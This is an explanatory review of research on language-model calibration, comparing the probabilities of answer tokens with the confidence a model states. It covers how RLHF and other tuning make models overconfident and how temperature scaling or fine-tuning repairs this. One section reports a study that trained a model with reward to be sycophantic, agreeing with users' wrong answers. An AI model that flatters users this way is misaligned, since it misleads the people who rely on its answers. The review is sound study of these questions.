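# Stated Confidence and Token Probabilities in Language Models after RLHF

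## What do token probability, stated confidence and calibration mean?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its answer to a question can sound fluent and still be wrong. Researchers commonly estimate how confident the model is in two ways. They can read off the probability that the network assigned to the words it wrote, called the answer's *token probability*. They can also ask the model how confident it is, and it writes a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". This is its *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence.

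A chatbot's stated confidence can differ greatly from the probability it assigns to its answer. Developers usually train chatbots further on human judgments of which replies are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained this way on factual questions and found that their stated confidence typically matched their accuracy better than the probabilities of their answers did. This result might suggest that such a model's token probabilities reflect how valuable an answer is to give, while its stated confidence is the better guide to what it takes to be true. Whether that follows depends first on what each of these quantities is.

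### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

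*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" as an illustration. Suppose a model gives "George" a probability of 0.90 as the first token of its answer, and gives "Washington" 0.98 once "George" is there (the numbers are invented). The whole answer has probability 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Papers often use the logarithm of this figure, the log-probability, because the log-probabilities of the tokens can be added instead of multiplying their probabilities. Long answers have low probabilities simply because more token probabilities are multiplied together. To remove that effect, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is about 0.94.

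A *base model* learns these probabilities from text alone. The training program gives the network a passage, looks up the probability the network assigned to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of those probabilities. The expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional ones, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If "George" follows a certain context nine times in ten, a probability of 0.90 gives the lowest average loss, and 0.99 gives a higher one. Training therefore pushes a base model toward accurate frequencies, but they are frequencies of text. After a bare question, for example, the model may write another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

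RLHF changes the target. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train the base model on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. The model learns to answer a question instead of extending it.
2. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to give any response a score.
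3. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

OpenAI applied the recipe to its model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score too hard can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The third step therefore carries a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols, training maximizes

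E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. The Greek letter π stands for the *policy*, meaning the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and π_ref is the model at the start of this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are, and β sets the price of the difference. A large β keeps the model near its starting point.

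The reward term favors moving probability onto whichever response scores best, and the penalty term pulls it back towards the old distribution. Neither term measures how often an answer is correct. Tian and colleagues give this as the reason to expect less reliable answer probabilities after RLHF, and they cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's became less reliable in later training. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert describes another, reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics problems. From here on, a *tuned model* is any base model that has been trained further to follow instructions or earn reward.

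### Four ways to get a confidence

The most direct method is to read the token probability of the answer, the 0.88 or 0.94 above. This needs no extra prompt, but it splits probability among different wordings of the same claim. A model with no doubt about the first president might give a third each to "Washington", "George Washington" and "It was George Washington". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that log-probabilities represent uncertainty over tokens, which are ways of expressing a claim, and not over the claim itself. One remedy is to offer lettered options, such as (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and read the probability of the letter. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model sees the options before it chooses.

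Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If eight of ten samples name Washington, in whatever wording, the confidence is 0.8. Counting by meaning handles paraphrases, provided there is a reliable way to judge which answers mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues used another language model for this. One practical reason to count was that many commercial models did not reveal token probabilities, and the "label probability" in their results is a frequency over ten samples. This frequency estimates the same distribution that the token probabilities describe, but coarsely, since ten samples are too few to distinguish 0.97 from 0.99.

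A third method, P(True), asks the model to judge a proposed answer. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer "George Washington" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability of the token for "True". This is still a token probability, but the token now represents a judgment about the answer, so the number of ways to phrase the answer no longer matters in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) calculates P(True) from the log-probability of the "True" option, while *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests both that version and one that counts how often the model replies "True" over repeated samples.

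Stated confidence, the last of the four, is how likely the model says its answer is to be correct. Tian and colleagues asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct, so a reply might be "George Washington" and "0.97". In other versions they asked for the probability in a second round, or for several guesses with a probability each. They also let the model choose from phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* first shows the model its own full response and uses a scale from 0 to 100.

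A model also assigns a probability to the tokens of the confidence number it states. For example, it might write "0.97" with probability 0.4, and "0.95" or "0.99" most of the rest of the time. If it writes "0.97", its stated confidence is 0.97, and 0.4 is only the probability of writing that number. The stated confidence can differ from the token probability of "George Washington", so comparing them is informative.

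### Calibration and the other measures

A confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with the frequency of being right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

With a finite set of answers nobody can check this at every p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the gaps:

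ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the number overall. Zero is best.

Papers calculate expected calibration error (ECE) in different ways. Guo and colleagues, like Kim and Kang, group answers into confidence bins of equal width and weight each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by the number of answers in it. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers and average the absolute gaps. Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average "(squared)" error, and squaring turns a gap of 0.1 into 0.01. ECE values are therefore safe to compare only within a paper.

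The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It doesn't require bins, and lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters, so a model that gave 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would score 1. The "AUC" in the tables of Tian and colleagues is a different measure, which tracks accuracy as a system answers only the questions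 it is most confident about.

*Temperature scaling* is a way to correct poor calibration by dividing all the scores, or equivalently all the log-probabilities, by one number T and normalizing again. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it. Suppose the three options for the first president have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. At T = 2 they become roughly 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. Washington is still the most probable option, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues choose T on a separate set of questions with known answers, then apply it to other questions.

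### One hundred answers

An invented example shows how the measures can differ. A model answers 100 questions like the one about the first president and gets 70 right. The token probability is 0.99 for every answer. The stated confidence is 0.9 for 50 of the answers, of which 42 are right, and 0.6 for the other 50, of which 28 are right. For comparison, a third signal is always 0.7, whatever the question.

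| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, always 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence, 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.193 | 0.67 |
| Constant 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

All the token probabilities fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.99 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.29. The Brier score is 0.294, and nearly all of it comes from the 30 wrong answers, each of which has a squared error of 0.99², or about 0.98. The AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same token probability as every wrong one.

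The stated confidences fall into two bins. In the upper bin, accuracy is 42/50, or 0.84, and confidence is 0.9. In the lower bin, accuracy is 0.56 and confidence is 0.6. The gaps of 0.06 and 0.04 average to an ECE of 0.05. For the AUROC, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 924 pairs, and the two tie in 952. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (924 + 476) / 2,100, or 0.67.

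The constant has the better ECE, but it is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%, which gives it a perfect ECE. A constant can also have the better ECE in real data. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems and compared it with a fixed number carried over from the training questions. On one test set of multiplication and division problems, the fixed number had a calibration error of 8.5% and the stated confidence 19.0%, although their Brier scores were almost the same.

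The Brier score reflects the difference because it combines calibration with how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower scores are better, and a constant equal to the overall accuracy scores 0.21 here. For the stated confidence, the two calibration gaps add 0.0026 to that baseline, and separating a group that is 84% right from one that is 56% right subtracts 0.0196, which gives 0.193. For the token probability, the calibration gap adds 0.084 and nothing is subtracted.

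Temperature scaling would correct the token probability's overconfidence but would not help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the remaining 0.01 in each case is on a single alternative, a temperature of about 5.4 turns every 0.99 into 0.7. The ECE drops to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because no single temperature can separate answers that started with identical distributions.

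### Calibration and credence

We can test empirically which signal is better calibrated by computing the table above for a real model, using a set of questions, a rule for marking answers and a way to obtain each confidence. It is a matter of interpretation which signal, if either, expresses the model's *credence*, meaning its degree of belief in a proposition. A credence of 0.97 that Washington was the first president is about history, whereas a probability of 0.88 for the string "George Washington" is, on its face, about what the model is likely to write.

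Good calibration does not show that a model has beliefs. A constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers are correct, but it expresses no view about any particular answer. An overconfident person has beliefs despite being badly calibrated. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual, without having the same "beliefs". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) hold that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that current evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if the models do have credences, current experimental techniques may not track them.

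## What does RLHF do to the probabilities of a model's answers?

To show that RLHF damages calibration, researchers need a model that was well calibrated before it. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options from BIG Bench, a large collection of language-model tests; MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects; and three smaller sets.

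The largest models were well calibrated on these questions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples. It was good even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that are difficult for language models, so a model can be well calibrated on a task it does badly. But the results depended heavily on the format of the questions. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

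They then ran what they call a quick experiment on policies tuned from the same base models with RLHF to give helpful and harmless replies. These policies looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem, and the same temperature worked on three tests. At that temperature, a probability of 0.97 on one of four options falls to about 0.68 if the other three share the rest equally.

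The success of this simple temperature adjustment suggests that the policies' probabilities still separated easy questions from hard ones and were mainly wrong in scale. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier tests of gender bias, where RLHF policies scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

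### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one for the pre-trained model and one for the post-trained model. Both plot accuracy against confidence, in bins, on the same subset of MMLU questions. OpenAI measured confidence using the log-probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D on each question. The report describes the pre-trained model as "highly calibrated", and the caption says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

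The charts compare GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI's report mentions RLHF and a second reward for safety, which came from GPT-4 classifiers that graded responses to risky prompts against a human-written rubric. But the report gives no details of how OpenAI built the datasets or of the training method, and nobody outside the company can tell from the charts which part of post-training changed the curve.

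In the report, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions from the exams that OpenAI used. These exams are not the MMLU subset in the charts, but the result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 became overconfident by forgetting answers. Its confidence probably rose while its accuracy stayed about the same.

Later papers have drawn stronger conclusions from the charts than the charts support. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from experiments on models whose training stages researchers can inspect.

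### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A low probability on the letter B can mean two different things. The model may doubt that B is right, or it may be likely to start its reply with something other than a letter, such as "Let's think step by step". He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, write this as a product:

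P(response | question) = P(response | question, format) · P(format | question)

Suppose a base model has a 0.2 probability of starting its answer with one of the option letters, and B accounts for 70% of that probability. The raw probability of B is then only 0.14, even though B is more likely than all the other options combined.

He et al. compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with two families of models tuned from them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They used seven tasks, from MMLU to film reviews. The base models were underconfident when the prompt had no examples and a bare letter format, because they put little probability on any letter. Adding five solved examples to the prompt corrected this, and the large base models were then well calibrated. The tuned models were overconfident with or without examples. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher expected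 calibration error (ECE) than its base model. The difference in accuracy between base and tuned models was smaller at larger sizes, and sometimes reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

They then tried to change only the format by training a 13-billion-parameter Llama base model to judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates, with the options written as "(A)" and "(B)". One version learned only from the opening bracket, which signals that a letter will follow. A second learned only from the letter, and a third from both. All three then answered MMLU questions without examples.

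The version trained on the bracket had nearly the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model with five examples. The other two versions were overconfident. This is the clearest causal evidence in the early literature that training on the choice of answer is enough to produce overconfidence, even without reward or human preferences. However, it comes from one model trained on one narrow task. Free-form answers have no bracket to mark where the format ends and the answer begins, and the paper presents the method only as a proof of concept.

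### Supervised tuning or preference training?

The Quora experiment suggests that supervised fine-tuning on good responses, the first step of the usual recipe, is one cause. He et al. also tracked 7-billion-parameter Llama models through their training stages. The models' confidence on MMLU rose with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference training, regardless of how accuracy changed.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that supervised fine-tuning generally made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse. They measured expected calibration error on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Calibration was worst after training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written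 tasks. OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers, did less harm, and after one pass through it the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model. Further passes undid this gain.

Reinforcement learning on top of the Alpaca model caused no significant further loss, even after three passes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLHF might do no more harm to a model that is already instruction-tuned. This conclusion calls for caution because GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses for the reward model. The reinforcement learning also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA greatly reduced the damage from supervised fine-tuning in the same paper, so it may have limited the damage from reinforcement learning too.

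*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later found nearly the reverse. It tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with direct preference optimization (DPO) added after the fine-tuning. DPO trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

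Work from 2026 mostly agrees that preference and reward training harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does, but supervised fine-tuning can harm it too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and LLaMA models from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The probabilities of the first token sharpened at every stage, which is harmless if accuracy rises too, but DPO and reinforcement learning also increased the number of confident errors, by a factor of up to 13.7. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised tuning alone can raise calibration error across languages. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on other tokens, reduced the error for every model and dataset tested.

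Supervised fine-tuning can improve even a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models whose last training step was reinforcement learning and trained them further in several ways. Supervised tuning on correct answers gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.135 and 0.809 for more reinforcement learning.

These results conflict less than they seem. The next-token loss used in supervised fine-tuning rewards accurate probabilities, but only on questions like those in the training data. A few passes over varied data should therefore do little harm to calibration, while many passes over narrow data make the model certain of its answers. The Quora task was narrow and very different from MMLU. In most direct comparisons, preference training or reinforcement learning raised overconfidence further, though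 Zhu and colleagues' experiment is the main exception.

Calibration can also worsen without human feedback. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, accuracy improved, but average confidence also rose, and the paper's measure of calibration error, PCE, increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

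### How much of the damage is reversible?

The temperature of 2.5 was also a decent first guess for other models. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, He and colleagues list the ECE on each of the 57 MMLU subjects before and after applying it. Their figures average 0.174 before the correction and 0.112 after, though calibration got worse in 15 subjects. ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.077 in professional law. In jurisprudence, where the model had been nearly calibrated, the correction lowered its confidence too far and ECE rose from 0.072 to 0.235.

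Using a different temperature for each subject works better, but estimating it from a handful of labeled questions is unreliable. He et al. instead chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model, using five questions per subject. This gave an average ECE of 0.096. The method requires access to a well-calibrated base model.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to repair calibration with more training. They fine-tuned four already tuned models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam set, a science set and MMLU, using the next-token loss on the correct letter. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from these sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science set not used in the training. The table gives the ECE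 on the training sources, then on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning gave all four models lower calibration error than temperature scaling on the familiar sources, but temperature scaling was slightly better for two of them on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy rose slightly after fine-tuning in every case, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of response quality. These models therefore did not have to lose calibration to be good assistants.

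Xiao and colleagues have a theory of when such a repair doesn't reduce accuracy. It depends on the highest accuracy that current methods could achieve with an ECE of exactly zero. If that accuracy were 60%, a model below 60% would be in the *calibratable regime*, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above 60% would be in the *non-calibratable regime*, where some calibration error is unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues place most preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime.

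To illustrate the second regime, they trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers. The Tulu model's accuracy on the familiar sources rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration, compared with 0.024 after the lighter fine-tuning. This result fits the theory but doesn't prove much, because the second regime follows from the definition of the threshold, and they acknowledge that finding the threshold for a real model is an open problem. High accuracy doesn't itself prevent good calibration, since a model that is always right and always certain has an ECE of zero.

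Both repairs adjust probabilities for a given prompt, but tuning may also change how much those probabilities depend on the prompt's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the total variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. A chat model can therefore give high probability to one answer under one wording and to a different answer under another, and a temperature fitted to a single wording would not reveal this.

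### Tuned models with little or no loss

Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after preference tuning a universal issue, but they picked their four models because each was notably poorly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. Their sample can show that a repair works, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. They also list Vicuna as an RLHF model, whereas its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. If Vicuna was trained only that way, its ECE of 0.142 is more evidence that overconfidence can arise without training on a reward.

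In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to damage a model's calibration deliberately, using reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. Each training prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. A reply earned +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". As a control, Sahoo trained a second copy with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, then measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on 1,000 MMLU questions.

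Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. The ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. Sahoo reports that these differences are not statistically significant, since differences of this size would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Sahoo also applied matrix scaling, a more flexible form of temperature scaling that can combine the log-probabilities of different options. This lowered the ECE to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the control, and Sahoo interprets the remaining difference as a lasting effect of the reward. But the starting model's ECE after scaling was 0.060, higher than either, which makes that interpretation hard to accept.

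The experiment probably couldn't have shown a large effect. It ran for only 750 steps with LoRA, and before training began the model had already corrected the user's wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts. The paper says it started from a base model with raw pretrained weights, but it also attributes the weak effect to the model's "instruction-tuned resistance". *Know When You're Wrong* likewise describes Qwen3 models as having already had reinforcement learning. Sahoo therefore measured how brief training with bad rewards affects a model that was already tuned, which leaves open what the original tuning had done.

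Overconfident token probabilities are a common but not inevitable result of tuning, seen in models from several developers and after several training methods. Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately. The contrast between tuned and base models may not hold when the model reasons before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but were miscalibrated, even without tuning, when they could reason first.

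## Are stated confidences better calibrated than the answers' probabilities?

A model whose answer probabilities are too high might still give a sensible estimate of its confidence when asked. The earliest evidence that a language model can do this comes from a model without RLHF. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The problems that were hard for GPT-3 were not the ones that are hard for people, so it could not succeed by copying how people express doubt.

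### Training GPT-3 to state a confidence

The researchers built a test suite called CalibratedMath, with 21 types of problem such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. They split most types into levels by number of digits and number format. The training set covered addition, subtraction and related tasks. At each level, they measured the share of 100 questions that GPT-3 answered correctly and used that share as the confidence label for every answer at the level. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the answer is labeled "Confidence: 19%".

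GPT-3 learned from these labels by supervised fine-tuning. Its answers stayed fixed, so only its stated confidence could improve. Lin and colleagues admit that the labels are crude. A correct answer like "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

They then tested the model on two other sets of problems. One had multiplication and division problems with a single right answer, and the other had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the questions with many right answers and 21% on the training set, so to be calibrated it had to state higher confidences than most of those it was trained on.

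The table compares the stated number with three alternatives: the token probability of the answer, which needed no training; a version of P(True) fine-tuned on whether each answer was right; and a constant taken from the training set. The figures are percentages, with the Brier score first and the calibration error second. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Many right answers | One right answer |
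|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Token probability | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Fine-tuned P(True) | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |

The stated number was clearly best on questions with many right answers. A model that could name any of dozens of primes spreads its probability over them, so each one gets a low token probability even if all of them are right. Stated confidence doesn't have this problem. On questions with one right answer, however, the base model's token probability was already good without training, and it beat the stated number on both measures. It also had the better Brier score when the researchers swapped the sets, training on multiplication and division and testing on addition and subtraction (15.5, against 17.0 for the stated number). So the experiment shows that a model can learn to state a useful confidence,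 but not that stated confidence is better in general.

GPT-3 might have learned only that problems with bigger numbers are harder. To check, Lin and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict the labels from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in one of five words. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 had the better Brier score, 12.7 against 17.7. On the questions with many right answers, the Brier scores were nearly equal, 29.0 for GPT-3 and 29.7 for the small model, although GPT-3 had the lower calibration error.

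"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also tested prompting GPT-3 with solved examples and confidence labels instead of fine-tuning it on them. With only a few examples GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated, but with 50 it did almost as well as after fine-tuning on more than 2,500. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model which of many kinds of arithmetic problem it gets wrong, so GPT-3 probably already had some of this information and needed to be shown how to report it.

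### Asking tuned models without further training

Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models for their confidence without first training them to state it. They tested five tuned models: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

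The simplest prompt asked for one best guess and its probability. When a prompt asked for two or four guesses, the one with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. Some prompts asked for the probabilities in a second round, and in one of these the model reasoned step by step before answering. When the model expressed its confidence in phrases instead of numbers, the researchers converted the phrases to probabilities using either their survey of 123 people or the model's own accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. The second method requires questions with known answers, in addition to asking the model for its confidence.

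The baseline was the label probability, meaning the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer.

GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether an answer matched the reference. Requiring identical strings would have marked many right answers wrong because of their wording, making high confidence in them look like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in a small test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They scored answers to 100 TriviaQA questions with a string-matching rule that allowed for listed aliases, then checked every apparent error by hand. After they corrected the wrongly marked answers and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other.

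### Lower calibration error, especially with several guesses

Tian and colleagues report in their abstract that stated confidence often had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the label probability. For gpt-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, asking for one guess and its probability was enough to reduce ECE from 0.140 to 0.068.

The same prompt helped much less on the other two sets. With one guess, ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.234 on SciQ and from 0.451 to 0.389 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses lowered it to 0.065 on SciQ and 0.203 on TruthfulQA. Even with four guesses, ECE on TruthfulQA was higher than the label probability's 0.140 on TriviaQA, so stated confidence was still far from reliable on questions designed to mislead.

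Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of more guesses to a finding in psychology that people judge better after considering alternatives. There may also be a more mechanical reason. A model that lists four competing answers with probabilities adding up to at most 1 has less probability left for its top answer. If the model would otherwise have been overconfident, as gpt-3.5-turbo was on SciQ, this alone lowers the ECE, even if considering alternatives didn't improve the model's judgment, so we can't use ECE to distinguish the two explanations.

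The other variations mattered less. Stating confidence as a number worked about as well as using a phrase, or better, and step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not improve the calibration of the stated confidence. These models had little or no training in long reasoning, so these results may not hold for later reasoning models.

The results also varied between models. GPT-4's stated confidence was very well calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.024 for a single guess, compared with 0.078 for its label probabilities. Claude 2's stated confidence was generally a little better calibrated than gpt-3.5-turbo's, and Claude 1's was much worse. Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only one of the five models with public weights, had worse-calibrated stated confidence than the others. Its stated confidence was better than its label probabilities by some measures but not by others, and the gain was clearest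 on TruthfulQA.

The largest improvements may be overstated, because the researchers tried many ways of asking for a confidence but only one way of counting answers. If one picks the best prompt for each question set after seeing the results, some of its lead will be luck. The one-guess figures avoid this problem and still favor stated confidence for gpt-3.5-turbo on all three sets, but the margins on SciQ and TruthfulQA are much smaller than the headline improvement.

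### Calibration improved, but ranking often didn't

Tian and colleagues also report two measures that are less sensitive to general overconfidence. One is the Brier score after temperature scaling. They fit a temperature for each method before calculating the score, which can correct a method that is overconfident across the board. The score then depends mostly on how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones and on how many answers are right.

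The other is their AUC, the average accuracy as a system goes from its most confident answer to its least. Higher is better. Multiplying every confidence by the same number does not change the AUC.

For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, these measures give a different picture from ECE:

| Measure | Label probability | Stated confidence, one guess |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| Brier score after temperature scaling (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.084 |
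| AUC (higher is better) | 0.950 | 0.937 |

Stated confidence cut the ECE by more than two-thirds but was slightly worse on the other two measures. Those two differences are too small, with 1,000 questions, to show that GPT-4's label probabilities were the better signal. Still, the only advantage of stated confidence here was its scale. Asking GPT-4 for a number would not have helped someone who could correct the label probabilities with a single temperature, or who only wanted to know which answers to check first.

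For Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence was often worse than the label probability on these two measures. The most widespread advantage of stated confidence is therefore in calibration as measured by ECE. This fits Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which adjusting a single temperature corrected most of the miscalibration in the RLHF policies' probabilities. If tuning mainly puts the probabilities on the wrong scale, a model that states lower confidence will have a much lower ECE, even if its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the probabilities do.

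The two methods also do not always score the same answer. The label probability is for the most common of ten answers, while the stated confidence is for the guess the model gave with it. The most common answer can be more accurate than a single guess, and both the Brier score and AUC improve when more of the answers are right. Some of the label probability's small lead for GPT-4 may therefore come from better answers, but the published averages don't show how much.

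### Ten samples are not a token probability

The baseline's most important limit is that it is coarse, since a share of ten samples can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, all ten samples will be that answer about 35% of the time, and the label probability will then be 1.0.

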